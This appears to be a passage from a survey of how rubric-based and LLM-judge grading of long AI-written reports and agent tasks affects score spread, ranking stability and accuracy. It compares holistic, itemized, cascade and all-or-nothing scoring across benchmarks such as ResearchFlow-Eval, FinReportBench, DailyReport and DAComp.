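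The all-or-nothing rule widens the gap between the strong systems but also increases the noise, so they are no easier to tell apart. On 100 tasks, the gap between them is 5.3 standard errors if the evaluator averages the five parts and 5.1 under the all-or-nothing rule. For the weak systems, the gaps are 3.2 and 1.0, so the rule discards most of the information about them. In practice, a system that does well on one part of a task often does well on the others, so systems pass all five parts more often than this calculation suggests.

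Some benchmarks require both a high overall score and a minimum score on each component. *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital work, counts a task as passed if its overall score is at least 85% and no component scores below 3. Raising the 85% cutoff to 95% reduces the pass rate from 31.7% to 7.4%, and two systems then pass no tasks. Lowering the cutoff to 75% increases the pass rate to 53.9%. The systems' ranking hardly changes for cutoffs between 75% and 90% but becomes less stable at 95%.

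The minimum score for each component made little difference. Only five more runs would have passed without it, because runs that scored 85% overall rarely had a component below 3. A high cutoff for the average can therefore exclude most uneven work without a separate minimum, but this depends on the weights. A report can omit a part with a small weight and still reach the cutoff.

### ResearchFlow-Eval

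*ResearchFlow-Eval* applies the procedure to an entire research project. Its main task comes from a published paper on predicting movement from brain recordings. An AI system receives a research brief and the data, then works through seven stages: the four planning stages described earlier, experiments, analysis of the results and paper writing. The 99 rubric items are derived from the original paper, and a specialist reviewed them before any system ran.

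The research has to establish ten claims, each with a fixed success criterion. For one claim, the new method must beat every listed alternative on data from all three subjects.

The judge rates each item from 0 to 4 using descriptions written for that item. An experiment plan gets a 1 if it only names an experiment or its goal, a 3 if someone could carry it out except for one limited gap, and a 4 if it is complete. For each claim, one rating covers the quality of the result and another covers how much of the required work the system carried out. A sound experiment with a negative result can still get a 3 for the work. The judge also decides whether the claim met its criterion, but this verdict doesn't count toward the score.

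Grading one project takes nine calls. The experiments and the paper need two each, and every other stage needs one. Software averages the ratings and combines them into an overall score:

$$S = 0.3\,P + 0.5\,E + 0.2\,A$$

Here $P$ is the score for planning, $E$ for the experiments, and $A$ for analysis and writing. Eight integrity gates cover problems such as invented experiments. If the judge finds verifiable evidence of such a problem, every item that relies on the affected material scores zero. If the judge can't tell how far the most serious kinds of contamination spread, the whole project scores zero.

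The developers ran each of nine systems on the project twice, and two judges, claude-opus-5 and gpt-6-astra, graded every run. One system, AutoResearchClaw, failed partway through both times. On average, the systems scored 60.9 for planning, 42.2 for the experiments and 45.7 for analysis and writing. Every system averaged higher for planning than for the experiments, by 6.3 to 37.7 points. The table shows four of the systems, with each score averaged over both runs and both judges.

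| System | Planning | Experiments | Analysis and writing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 78 | 66 | 72 | 71 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 56 | 41 | 40 | 45 |
| DeepScientist | 59 | 21 | 44 | 37 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 41 | 18 | 0 | 21 |

The rubric for the experiments may be stricter than the one for planning, so these scores don't prove that experiments are harder for the systems. Some of the points lost on the experiments came from mistakes in earlier stages. When three of the systems started each stage from the original paper's version of the earlier stages, their scores for the experiments rose by about 19 to 31 points.

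A weighted average can still hide a failure at one stage. Both judges gave DeepScientist 0 for the quality of its results on all ten claims in both runs. But it scored higher for analysis and writing than Codex with GPT-5.5, which did produce some usable results. A cascade rule could have withheld DeepScientist's credit for analysis and writing because it had no usable results to analyze or write up.

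The two judges ranked the systems almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98, but sometimes disagreed widely on the scores. For the second run of Codex with GPT-6 Astra, claude-opus-5 gave an overall score of 92.3 and gpt-6-astra gave 63.5. Claude-opus-5 found that only three of the ten claims met their criterion, but it gave all ten a 4 for both result quality and completed work. Under the score descriptions, only claims that meet their criterion should get a 4. Limiting the other seven to a 3 would lower claude-opus-5's overall score by about 4 points.

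Splitting the work into items therefore didn't keep the judge consistent. All these ratings and verdicts came from one call, and software could have compared them and flagged the conflict.

### FinReportBench

*FinReportBench* (Tang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a case in which three finance professionals read 75 AI-written reports and gave every one the lowest of five scores for readiness. The ratings therefore couldn't show which reports were closer to being usable. In interviews, the experts said they first check whether a document is readable, then whether it is recognizably a professional research report, and only then whether it has all the expected details.

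The first four of the benchmark's 35 rubric items check that the document displays properly, and a report that fails any required check scores zero. The next four check that it is a research report rather than a web page or a slide deck. The last 27 check completeness, including sources, charts, risk disclosures and the names of the publisher and analysts. The judge sees images of the pages as well as the text, and marks each item as pass, partial or fail.

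Weak identity reduces the credit for completeness. With $g_1$ for the identity points a report earns out of $d_1$, and $g_2$ for the completeness points it earns out of $d_2$, the total is

$$S = 100 \times \frac{g_1 + (g_1/d_1)\,g_2}{d_1 + d_2}$$

Suppose identity is worth 20 points and completeness 80. A report with half the identity points and all the completeness points scores 10 + 0.5 × 80 = 50, compared with 90 in a plain total. A report with all the identity points and half the completeness points scores 60 under both rules. The discount therefore applies only from identity to completeness, and it grows gradually as a report loses identity points.

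Nine models scored between 15.1 and 22.6 out of 100. MiniMax M2.7 scored highest, averaging 40.0 for identity and 46.6 for completeness. Without the discount, its total would have fallen between those two figures, so the discount roughly halved its score. Nearly every report passed the first four checks, so they did little to separate the models.

Three of the four identity items didn't separate the models either. Nearly every report passed one and failed another, and all nine models got about half the credit on the third. On the fourth, average credit ranged from 4% to 22%, and the three models that scored highest on it also had the three highest totals. Because the identity score multiplies all the completeness points, this item can affect the total far more than its weight suggests. Tang and colleagues call the total provisional, publish the layer scores beside it, and advise against treating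 small gaps as real differences in ability.

They also checked the scores against experts, who sorted 18 reports into three tiers. The top tier held three reports by professionals, the middle tier held two AI-written reports, and the bottom tier held the other 13, also AI-written. This gives 71 pairs of reports from different tiers. Two judges' scores put all 71 pairs in the experts' order, and a third judge's scores did so for 70. But 45 of the pairs compare a professional's report with an AI-written one, and the other 26 each compare one of the two middle-tier reports with a bottom-tier one. The test shows that the scores can detect large differences, but not that they can rank nine models whose totals lie within 7.5 points.

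### The AI Security Institute's long-form tasks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, combined a strict score with a more forgiving one. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink) describes tasks in which a model writes detailed instructions for a scientific project, such as making a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the modification spread to other plants. Experts write the rubric, and a language model grades the instructions.

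The strict score runs from 0 to 10, and each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. To reach the first level, the instructions have to identify the enzyme that the pesticide disables and put the resistant version of its gene into the chloroplasts, parts of the plant cell with their own DNA. Putting the gene there limits its spread through pollen. The judge goes through the levels in order and stops at the first unmet requirement. A score of 5 or more means the instructions could work, and higher scores mean success is more likely.

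Two sets of instructions can both score 2 because they omit the same essential step, even if one would otherwise have scored 3 and the other 8. The judge therefore also gives a partial-credit score, which is the percentage of points earned on a single list of requirements from all levels. The evaluators assign each requirement 1 to 4 points for importance and difficulty. Publishing both scores shows whether the instructions are likely to work and how much useful content they contain.

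The judge grades each answer ten times, and the evaluators report the median. This reduces the effect of occasional odd scores but can't correct a judge that is consistently too lenient. When experts checked a small sample of petunia instructions that the judge had rated as feasible, they downgraded more than 70%, often because the instructions used a generic vector (the DNA carrier that delivers the new gene) when the rubric required a named one. The experts followed the rubric closely, so in these cases the judge had failed to enforce a written condition.

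The experts checked only answers that the judge had rated highly, so they could find overly generous scores but not feasible answers that the judge had wrongly rejected. The models are also long out of date. The best, OpenAI's o1-preview, dates from 2024. The judge rated 86% of its answers as feasible, which is probably too high given how many such ratings the experts lowered.

Pencharz and colleagues found another weakness in the ladder: once an answer fails a step, the score doesn't measure how it does on later ones. They proposed dividing each task into subtasks with separate rubrics, estimating the probability of success on each, and multiplying the probabilities to get the chance that the whole project works. Five subtasks with a 90% chance each, for example, would give 59%. This assumes that the subtasks succeed or fail independently. If one misunderstanding tends to ruin several subtasks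 at once, the true chance of success is higher than the product.

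## What happens to the spread when the grading changes

The most direct test would have one judge grade the same long reports twice, once with a holistic score and once subtask by subtask. No published study seems to do exactly this. The closest studies use chat replies or exam answers, change both the judge and the grading method, or compare ways of adding up scores without including a holistic score.

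### The same answers graded whole and item by item

The closest comparison, *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), uses chat replies. *Prosa* collected replies from 16 models to 1,000 conversations that Brazilian users had held with a chatbot, and three judges from different companies graded every reply. For the holistic score, each judge read a checklist as guidance and gave one mark from 1 to 10. For the itemized score, each judge answered yes or no to every rubric item, about 13 per conversation, and a model's score was its share of yes answers. The researchers then recalculated the itemized scores after dropping about a third of the items.

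| Grading | Best model minus worst, out of 100 | Models with the same rank from the two judges who differed most |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic | 33.5 | 7 of 16 |
| Itemized, all items | 33.3 | 14 of 16 |
| Itemized, a third of the items dropped | 48.9 | 16 of 16 |

Splitting the judgment into items did not change the spread. If the researchers converted the 1–10 marks by multiplying them by ten, the lowest possible holistic score was 10, and rescaling the scores to the full 0–100 range would raise the holistic spread to about 37. The ranking did change. With holistic scores, one judge put Gemini 3 Pro first and the other two put GPT-5.2 first. With the reduced set of items, all three judges produced the same order, led by GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 had also written the items, which may have favored its replies, and the study has no human scores to check the order against.

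The spread grew only when the researchers dropped items. They removed items that all 16 models passed or all failed, items whose verdicts changed between repeated runs, and items that the two best models failed and the worst model passed. This cut the number of items from 12,920 to 8,408. The best model passed about 4,300 more items than the worst before the cut, and about 4,100 more afterward. The gap in points grew because the researchers divided this slightly smaller difference by a much smaller number of items. The third filter is also circular, since it uses the ranking to choose items that then support the ranking.

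*FinResearchBench II* selects items in a similar way for long financial reports. It keeps an item only if three judges agree on it for each of ten products' reports, and if at least one report passes and at least one fails. The second condition removes items that don't separate the ten products, but some of those items might separate an eleventh. If all ten reports disclose the main risks, the item about risks is removed, and a new product that never mentions them loses no points for the omission.

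*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) offers a clue about what does change the spread. Six judges graded the same answers to 12 questions from Taiwanese national exams under three conditions. They graded first with the full rubric, which had separate criteria with defined levels and an official answer where one existed, then with only the official answer, and finally with neither. Lin measured how far apart the judges placed six AI-written answers on the five questions where the answers clearly differed in score.

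Without the criteria, the median spread was 114% of its original size, so dividing the marks among criteria hadn't widened it. Without the official answer, the spread fell to 68% and the scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. How much the spread shrank depended on whether the judge could work out the answer alone. It stayed the same for a mathematics question and a civics question, but fell to about a third for questions that a judge could only check against the official answer. This suggests that a rubric spreads scores mainly by giving the judge information about the right answer that it would otherwise lack. For a bus report, that information could be the requirement to compare the winter range with the longest route.

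Most of these answers were short, and the results for essays were different. Under all three conditions, scores for the six essays on a question differed by no more than 4% of full marks, even when the rubric had 26 levels. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell which were better written. Lin had no human marks to settle this.

*Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), which describes oral-style exams that students take by chat, found fewer top grades when the grader read the whole transcript than when it updated its assessment after every turn. The original turn-by-turn grader gave the top grade to 20 of 40 attempts. A different model that read each finished transcript gave it to only 2, and moved most of the others to a lower grade, S. The researchers repeated the whole-transcript grading with the original model and concluded that the difference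 came from the procedure, not the model. A turn isn't a subtask, and the scores may have bunched at S instead, but the result shows that grading in steps doesn't by itself keep scores away from the top.

*Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which research teams built automatic graders for 640 long research reports on 40 questions from DeepResearch Bench. Some teams used holistic judges, which graded each report as a whole, and others scored each criterion separately. One team that scored about 20 criteria per question got no tied reports, and it named ties as a major source of error for holistic judges. But the teams also used different models, prompts and corrections, and the organizers published each method's agreement with human scores, not the spread of its scores. In the final ranking, teams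 that scored by criterion came first and sixth of eight, and a team with a holistic judge came third.

### DailyReport

*DailyReport*, the benchmark of everyday search questions, gives each report several scores that differ in what they cover and how strictly they are totaled. Han and colleagues wrote 150 tasks with 3,546 rubric items. The user mainly wants facts in 100 of the tasks and mainly wants analysis in the other 50. They tested 17 systems: five commercial deep research products, six models with search tools, and the same six models inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Gemini 3 Flash graded the reports.

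A subtask can receive scores on three dimensions. Instruction following is scored 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on how fully the report did what the user asked. Factuality is scored between 0 and 1, based on the judge's web searches to check the report's claims. Rationality is scored 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on how coherent the reasoning is.

The scoring is a cascade, because a list of universities that the report never gives can't be accurate or inaccurate. With $a_k$ for instruction following and $f_k$ for factuality on subtask $k$, a task's factuality score is

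$$F = \frac{\sum_k a_k f_k}{\sum_k a_k}$$

summed over the subtasks that have a factuality item. A missed subtask has $a_k = 0$ and drops out of both sums, so a report doesn't lose factuality points by skipping a subtask. Rationality works the same way. The omission does count in the combined score for a subtask, where $r_k$ is the rationality score:

$$o_k = \frac{a_k\,(f_k + r_k)}{2}$$

Han and colleagues then use each subtask's priority to turn the combined scores into a user preference score from 1 (unhelpful) to 4 (perfect). The task writers set these priorities by estimating how a user would rate a report that failed only that subtask. A subtask has top priority if the user would call the report unhelpful, second priority if they would call it deficient, and third if they would still find it acceptable. Some third-priority subtasks also form groups, because failing several of them would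 make the report deficient.

A report gets a 4 only if every subtask is perfect. It gets a 1 if its top-priority subtasks all score zero, if the average for second-priority subtasks and groups is below 0.3, or if that average and the top-priority average are both below 0.5. To get a 3, it must average at least 0.5 on the top-priority subtasks and 0.7 on the others, with no zero on any second-priority subtask. All remaining reports get a 2. These rules let strong subtasks offset weak ones much less than a weighted average does, since an excellent answer to a minor subtask can't make up for missing the main one.

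The table shows six of the 17 systems. The fifth column is the share of subtasks that passed every criterion on every applicable dimension.

| System | Instruction following | Factuality | Rationality | Subtasks passing every criterion | User preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search | 0.982 | 0.835 | 0.930 | 0.484 | 2.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search | 0.976 | 0.796 | 0.820 | 0.261 | 2.79 |
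| Gemini 3.1 Pro with search | 0.976 | 0.730 | 0.802 | 0.291 | 2.63 |
| Grok 3 Deep Research | 0.917 | 0.731 | 0.909 | 0.301 | 2.48 |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 0.967 | 0.616 | 0.856 | 0.228 | 2.42 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 0.934 | 0.612 | 0.662 | 0.119 | 2.17 |

Across all 17 systems, average instruction following ran from 0.917 to 0.989, and 15 of the systems scored at least 0.960. The share of subtasks passing every criterion ran from 0.119 to 0.484, a range five times as wide. About half of that range comes from the two versions of GPT-5.4, without which the highest share would be 0.301.

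Both of these figures come from subtask grading, so they don't prove that subtask grading widens the spread. The same judge scored the same subtasks, and nobody gave the reports a holistic score. The wider figure also includes factuality and rationality, and it is stricter because failing one criterion fails the whole subtask.

By a rough calculation, a plain average of the three dimensions would run from 0.736 for Qwen Deep Research to 0.916 for GPT-5.4 with search. Adding factuality and rationality therefore widens the gap between the highest and lowest scores from 0.07 to 0.18, and requiring every criterion to be met roughly doubles that gap to about 0.37.

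The choice of score also changes the order of the systems. Grok 3 Deep Research came last on instruction following but third on subtasks passing every criterion. It would be fourth on the plain average, so most of its rise comes from the added dimensions, especially reasoning, where it was strong. It ranked 13th on user preference. Han and colleagues' explanation for such mismatches is that a system can pass fewer subtasks and still please users more if it passes the ones that matter most to them.

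To check how stable the scores were, Han and colleagues repeated the evaluation three times for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each with search tools. The next table compares the spread among all 17 systems with the typical standard deviation between repeated runs. Figures are in percentage points, except for user preference, which is scored from 1 to 4.

| Score | Range | Standard deviation between systems | Standard deviation between runs | Ratio of the two deviations |
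|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 7.2 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 8 |
| Factuality | 22.3 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 4 |
| Rationality | 27.1 | 6.7 | 0.6 | 11 |
| Subtasks passing every criterion | 36.5 | 9.4 | not reported | |
| User preference | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.009 | 20 |

Factuality scores are four times as spread out as instruction-following scores, but they separate the systems only half as well relative to the noise. Most of the noise in factuality comes from Gemini, whose score varied by 2.7 points between runs. All these noise figures are rough because they come from only three systems with three runs each.

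GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both with search, were only 0.6 points apart on instruction following, or about 1.7 standard errors for a single run of each. They were 11 points apart on rationality, or about 17 standard errors.

There is no repeat-run figure for the share of subtasks that pass every criterion, but we can put a rough upper limit on its sampling error. A subtask has at most three rubric items, so the benchmark contains at least 1,182 subtasks. If they were independent, a share of 0.26 would have a standard error of no more than 0.013. GPT-5.4's lead over every other model is far larger than this, but four systems have shares between 0.250 and 0.265, so sampling error could explain their order.

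Repeated runs of one judge also miss some of the noise. In the NTCIR contest, the winning team found that changing the order of the rubric criteria moved the scores far more than rerunning the judge, so it graded every report with the criteria in both orders and averaged the results. In *RubricAtlas*, the benchmark of Chinese financial reports, Wang and colleagues graded 100 reports again after slightly shortening part of the instructions. The standard deviation was 4.1 points for a single report, which implies about 0.4 for a system's average over 98 tasks. Two systems would then need to be about 1.2 points apart to differ by two standard errors. Their results with a second judge fit this estimate. The second judge reversed the order of one of the 36 pairs of systems that the first had placed more than one point apart, and none of the 28 pairs more than two points apart.

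### The same work under three totals

*DailyReport* changes both what it measures and how it combines the scores, so a better test of the combining method would hold the work and the checks fixed. *DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this with data pipelines, which are chains of programs in which each one uses the results of earlier ones. Software runs the programs and compares their output with the correct output, so a judge's habits can't affect the scores.

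For the isolated score, each program is tested with correct inputs, even if the system's own earlier programs would have supplied wrong ones. For the cascade score, a program gets no credit if anything it depends on is wrong. For the all-correct score, a task counts only if every program in it is right. Lei and colleagues report only isolated and cascade scores for the 30 tasks that involve building a pipeline from scratch, and only cascade and all-correct scores for the 50 tasks that involve changing an existing one. The models had eight attempts at each task, and the last two columns show the results over all eight.

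| Model | Building: isolated | Building: cascade | Changing: best cascade | Changing: all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.0 | 30.8 | 47.2 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 27.7 | 38.9 | 8 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 54.2 | 23.6 | 39.8 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 50.0 | 22.3 | 35.0 | 10 |
| o3 | 35.6 | 15.1 | 32.1 | 6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.2 | 2.4 | 21.9 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.3 | 1.3 | 19.1 | 2 |

The stricter rule narrowed the range of scores in both comparisons because the strong models had more points to lose. On the building tasks, the range fell from 46.7 points with isolated scores to 29.5 with the cascade, and the standard deviation fell from 18 to 12. On the other tasks, the range fell from 28.1 points with the cascade to 18 with the all-correct score. But the cascade widened the relative differences between models, which the range does not show. GPT-5 scored four times as high as Qwen3-8B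 on isolated programs and more than 23 times as high under the cascade.

The rankings barely changed. All seven models kept their places on the building tasks. On the tasks with an all-correct score, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell behind DeepSeek-V3.1, but only by one task, which is worth two points. The two weakest models tied at one solved task each.

The cascade also shows that in the calculations of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, errors inherited from earlier programs were about three times as common as new ones. In a bus report, the equivalent would be a wrong diesel price in the evidence stage that makes the cost comparison wrong, and then the recommendation. Isolated scoring deducts points only for the wrong price, while cascaded scoring also deducts them for every error that follows from it.

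### When partial credit separates systems and when it doesn't

All-or-nothing grading can give weak systems the same score even when some get further than others. *MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on everyday work on a Mac. In 140 of its tasks, the agent has to use several applications, and software checks two to seven sub-goals per task, such as whether a new calendar exists and whether it contains each of three events. UI-TARS-72B-DPO and UI-TARS-1.5-7B each completed two of these 140 tasks (1.4%), but the larger model reached 12.9% of the sub-goals and the smaller one 8.9%.

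An agent can earn some of that credit by doing nothing, because a few checks only confirm that it hasn't damaged existing files. Two models that couldn't produce usable commands in one of the tested setups stopped after a single step and still scored 4.9%. The 4-point difference between the UI-TARS models may be real, but the smaller model's score of 8.9% overstates its progress.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports many more ties on tasks that take an agent over an hour, such as reproducing a published experiment or repairing a faulty data pipeline. Ten of the 17 models completed none of the 46 tasks perfectly. With partial credit for subtasks, the models' averages ranged from 0.10 to 0.51. Even when 95% of the credit counts as completing a task, 62.8% of all runs make some progress but fall short. Four models completed one task each at that threshold, and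 their partial-credit averages ranged from 0.27 to 0.32.

The two kinds of score also rank the models somewhat differently, with a rank correlation of 0.74. Kimi K2.6 completed no tasks even at the lower threshold, but five of its runs earned at least 75% of the credit, and the best earned 94%. Whether it should rank above a model that completed one task but made less progress on the others depends on whether nearly finished work is useful.

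Partial credit can also narrow the spread. In *Act As a Real Researcher*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) gave agents 82 small research jobs, such as reviewing a paper or checking whether its authors had left out unfavorable results. Test scripts checked several requirements for each job. The 20 combinations of model and agent software met 72.9% to 89.7% of the requirements but completed only 39.9% to 68.3% of the jobs. The standard deviation was 4.8 points for requirements met and 7.7 for jobs completed.

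Partial credit raised every agent's score, by 19.1 to 35.9 points according to the results table, although the text lists the smallest gain as 21.7. The two agents with the lowest completion rates gained 35.9 and 32.7 points, while the best agent gained 21.4, so partial credit tended to narrow the gap between weaker and stronger agents. On the jobs they failed, agents still met 52% to 66% of the requirements on average.

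One job shows what can earn those points. Agents had to review a paper with invented data, which they could have spotted because all the results ended in the same digits. Almost every agent missed this and listed smaller problems. Wang and colleagues describe one agent whose answers came close to many of the scoring criteria but missed the fabrication.

Completion rates are more spread out, but they are also noisier. Each agent tried each job once, so a completion rate of 55% has a standard error of up to 5.5 points, while the best agent led the next one by 3.7 points.

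The arithmetic of all-or-nothing rules explains why partial credit had opposite effects on the spread of scores for the research jobs and the Mac tasks. As in the earlier five-part example, requiring all $k$ parts of a task multiplies a small difference in the pass rate $p$ by about $kp^{k-1}$. The research jobs have about six requirements each. For $k = 6$, the factor is above 1 when $p$ is above about 0.70, and every agent scored above that. The Mac tasks have about four sub-goals each, so the threshold is about 0.63, and only two of the 32 combinations of model and software scored higher. An all-or-nothing rule should therefore spread out the agents on the research jobs and push most of those on the Mac tasks toward zero, which is what happened. The thresholds are approximate because requirements within a task aren't independent.

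The bus rubric has twelve subtasks, which puts the threshold at about 0.80. On this rubric, the rule will do little to separate systems that complete nine or ten subtasks, but it will spread out those that complete eleven. An evaluator can estimate this effect from a few trial reports before choosing a rule.

Partial credit spreads scores over more of the scale, but the added differences don't always reflect the quality of the work. In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026), four judges applied rubrics to 770 runs in which AI agents analyzed biological data, and software separately checked the final answers. The average rubric score was above zero for 94.2% of the runs, but its correlation with how often the agent reached the right answer was only 0.36. Rubric scores also differed systematically between models, and the study attributes part of this to the style of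 their work and possibly to the judges' preferences.

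## Whether finer grading is also more accurate

A wider spread is an improvement only if the larger gaps match real differences in quality. To check this, researchers need answers whose quality they already know, such as ones that experts have marked or that the researchers have deliberately left incomplete. Such tests don't show that finer grading is more accurate in general. It tends to improve accuracy when the judge works from a list of what the answer should contain, but can reduce it when the judge starts from what the answer says or scores small pieces without seeing the whole.

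### Starting from the answer or from the requirements

A judge can break a report into claims and check each one, but this doesn't catch omissions. If a report on buses never mentions winter range, there is no claim about it to check. A judge given a list of required work that includes winter range has to look for it and can mark it as missing.

Zhang (2026) measured how much this matters in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*. The judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partially or not at all. A correct answer that left out part of the reference counted as partially supported.

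Zhang compared four grading designs. In the holistic design, the judge weighed correctness, completeness and unsupported detail together. In the answer-side design, the judge split the candidate answer into claims and checked each one against the reference. In the reference-side design, it split the reference into claims and checked whether the candidate answer covered each one. The two-sided design did both.

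Zhang took 200 questions from each of three collections. ASQA contains ambiguous questions, so a full answer has to cover several readings. Each QAMPARI question has a list of correct answers. TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions. For each question, Zhang gave the judge two candidate answers, one of which was an exact copy of the reference. For ASQA and QAMPARI, the other contained only half of the correct answers. For TruthfulQA, it was wrong, usually because it repeated a misconception.

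The table shows the percentage of verdicts that one of the judges, GPT-4.1, got right.

| Design | ASQA, all answers | ASQA, incomplete answers | QAMPARI | TruthfulQA | Tokens per ASQA call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-side | 56.5 | 16.0 | 92.8 | 97.8 | 475 |
| Holistic | 72.0 | 46.5 | 99.8 | 96.8 | 410 |
| Two-sided | 80.3 | 61.0 | 98.8 | 98.0 | 701 |
| Reference-side | 93.3 | 87.0 | 99.5 | 97.3 | 526 |

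All four judges, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, were worse at noticing omissions when they graded an answer in parts (answer-side grading) than when they graded it whole (holistic grading). Holistic grading beat answer-side grading by 7.25 to 15.5 points on ASQA, where nearly all of the difference came from incomplete answers, and by 1.75 to 7 points on QAMPARI. Asking the answer-side judge to consider completeness didn't help. On a smaller set of 50 ASQA answers, Claude Opus 4.6 graded 78% correctly with or without that instruction, compared with 88% to 94% under three versions of the holistic instructions.

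The order reversed on TruthfulQA, where answer-side grading was 0.5 to 3.25 points more accurate than holistic grading, although the difference was statistically significant for only two of the four judges. A misconception appears as a false statement in the answer, so checking the answer's statements is a good way to find it.

The reference-side design is the closest of the four to subtask grading. Zhang tested it with three judges, and on ASQA it was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate than holistic grading while using 28% to 29% more tokens. The two-sided design used 71% to 74% more tokens than holistic grading and was less accurate than the reference-side design with every judge. It identified 52% to 80% of the incomplete answers, while the reference-side design identified 74.5% to 95%.

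The test suited the reference-side design unusually well, because the judge's list came from the same reference that Zhang cut in half to make the incomplete answers. The result shows that a judge with a list can tell which listed items an answer leaves out, but not that the list contains the right items.

When Zhang labeled 60 of the answers by hand, the ranking of the designs changed. Zhang thought nine of the incomplete ASQA answers were good enough to count as fully supported. One, for example, gave the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment but not the date Congress passed it. By these labels, the answer-side judges got 54 or 55 of the 60 verdicts right, the holistic judges 52 or 53, and the reference-side judges 50 to 52. These differences are tiny and depend on one person's opinion, but they show that which design is most accurate depends on whether an omission counts as a fault.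 In the city's bus report, an omission does count as a fault, as long as the list contains only work the city needs.

### One call or many

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested five grading methods for the research organization RAND. In the simplest, the single rubric, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a score in one call. Two others split the grading into parts. In one, the judge marks each item on a list 0 or 1 in a separate call, and software adds up the marks. In the other, criteria decomposition, a language model first turns a general rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria. In the last two, software rewrites or tunes the instructions.

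The tests used four sets of work that people had already scored: 235 school essays, 596 chatbot responses to harmful requests, 48 answers about biology techniques and 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier. Dev and colleagues split the grading by criteria decomposition for the essays and chatbot responses, and by a list of items for the biology answers and DNA orders. They measured each judge's average distance from the human scores, as a percentage of the scale. Each cell below gives this error with the single rubric first, then with the split grading.

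| Judge | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4 → 13.6 | 9.8 → 23.5 | 12.0 → 14.4 | 3.8 → 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 → 15.5 | 10.5 → 19.6 | 13.1 → 14.6 | 4.5 → 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8 → 14.2 | 11.4 → 21.8 | 15.2 → 13.6 | 4.1 → 8.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9 → 16.7 | 14.6 → 25.1 | 17.5 → 14.8 | 10.5 → 13.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6 → 18.0 | 13.3 → 38.7 | 26.3 → 15.5 | 6.0 → 8.1 |

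The single rubric had the smaller error in 17 of the 20 comparisons. Dev and colleagues' main result, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, is the single rubric's lead over two weak baseline graders (GPT-4.1 nano and an older model called Prometheus), not over the methods that split up the grading.

Criteria decomposition did worse than the single rubric with every judge, but its task was difficult. The experts had given each essay one overall mark, which the method had to reconstruct from six subcriteria written by a language model, with weights tuned on artificial essays. For the harmful requests, the human score was the sum of three people's marks of 0 or 1, so averaging nine subcriteria may have given partial credit where people gave full credit or none.

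The test on biology answers is closer to subtask grading, because experts had scored the answers against lists of 1 to 22 required items. The list method did better with the three smaller judges and slightly worse with the two larger ones. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku's improvement was large compared with the uncertainty. The single rubric contained the same items, so this test compares grading them in one call with grading them in many, and doesn't show what happens when a judge has no list.

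The single rubric had a smaller error than separate calls on the DNA records with all five judges, even though the records could run to tens of thousands of tokens and a judge can lose track of one item among many in long material. All five judges are older models that don't reason before answering, so the results may not hold for current ones.

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, found a much larger benefit from separate calls. Experts had marked whether each of 250 chatbot responses met every requirement in the user's instructions. GPT-4o's rank correlation with the experts was 0.17 when it answered all the yes/no questions about a response in one call, and 0.46 when it answered each question in a separate call. Llama-3.1-70B improved by almost the same amount. In the single call, the models leaned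 heavily toward "yes". Separate calls usually improved agreement on three sets of school essays too, but by less.

Huynh and colleagues found no consistent advantage for separate criteria over an overall mark. On the chatbot responses, GPT-4o's overall marks had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the experts' overall marks, compared with 0.46 for separate requirements. When it scored each essay trait in a separate call, its overall marks agreed with people's better than its marks for any single trait did on two of the three essay sets. But people may agree more easily on an overall mark than on its parts, as the three readers of the Korean essays did, so these figures don't show which method would produce the better total.

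GPT-4o's trait marks also ranked the essays much as its overall marks did. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.84, compared with 0.59 to 0.68 for the human marks. A halo effect would produce this pattern. But the human overall marks and trait marks came from different people using somewhat different criteria, which would lower their correlation.

### General items and specific ones

Rubric items can also differ in how closely they fit the question. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) compared four levels of detail using HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. At the coarsest level, the judge had no rubric and gave one score. At the second, it checked five general qualities, such as accuracy and completeness. The third level had 37 criteria that apply to many questions, and the fourth had criteria written for the particular question. Several judges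 from the Qwen family scored a good and a bad answer to each question, and Dhole counted how often the good one scored higher.

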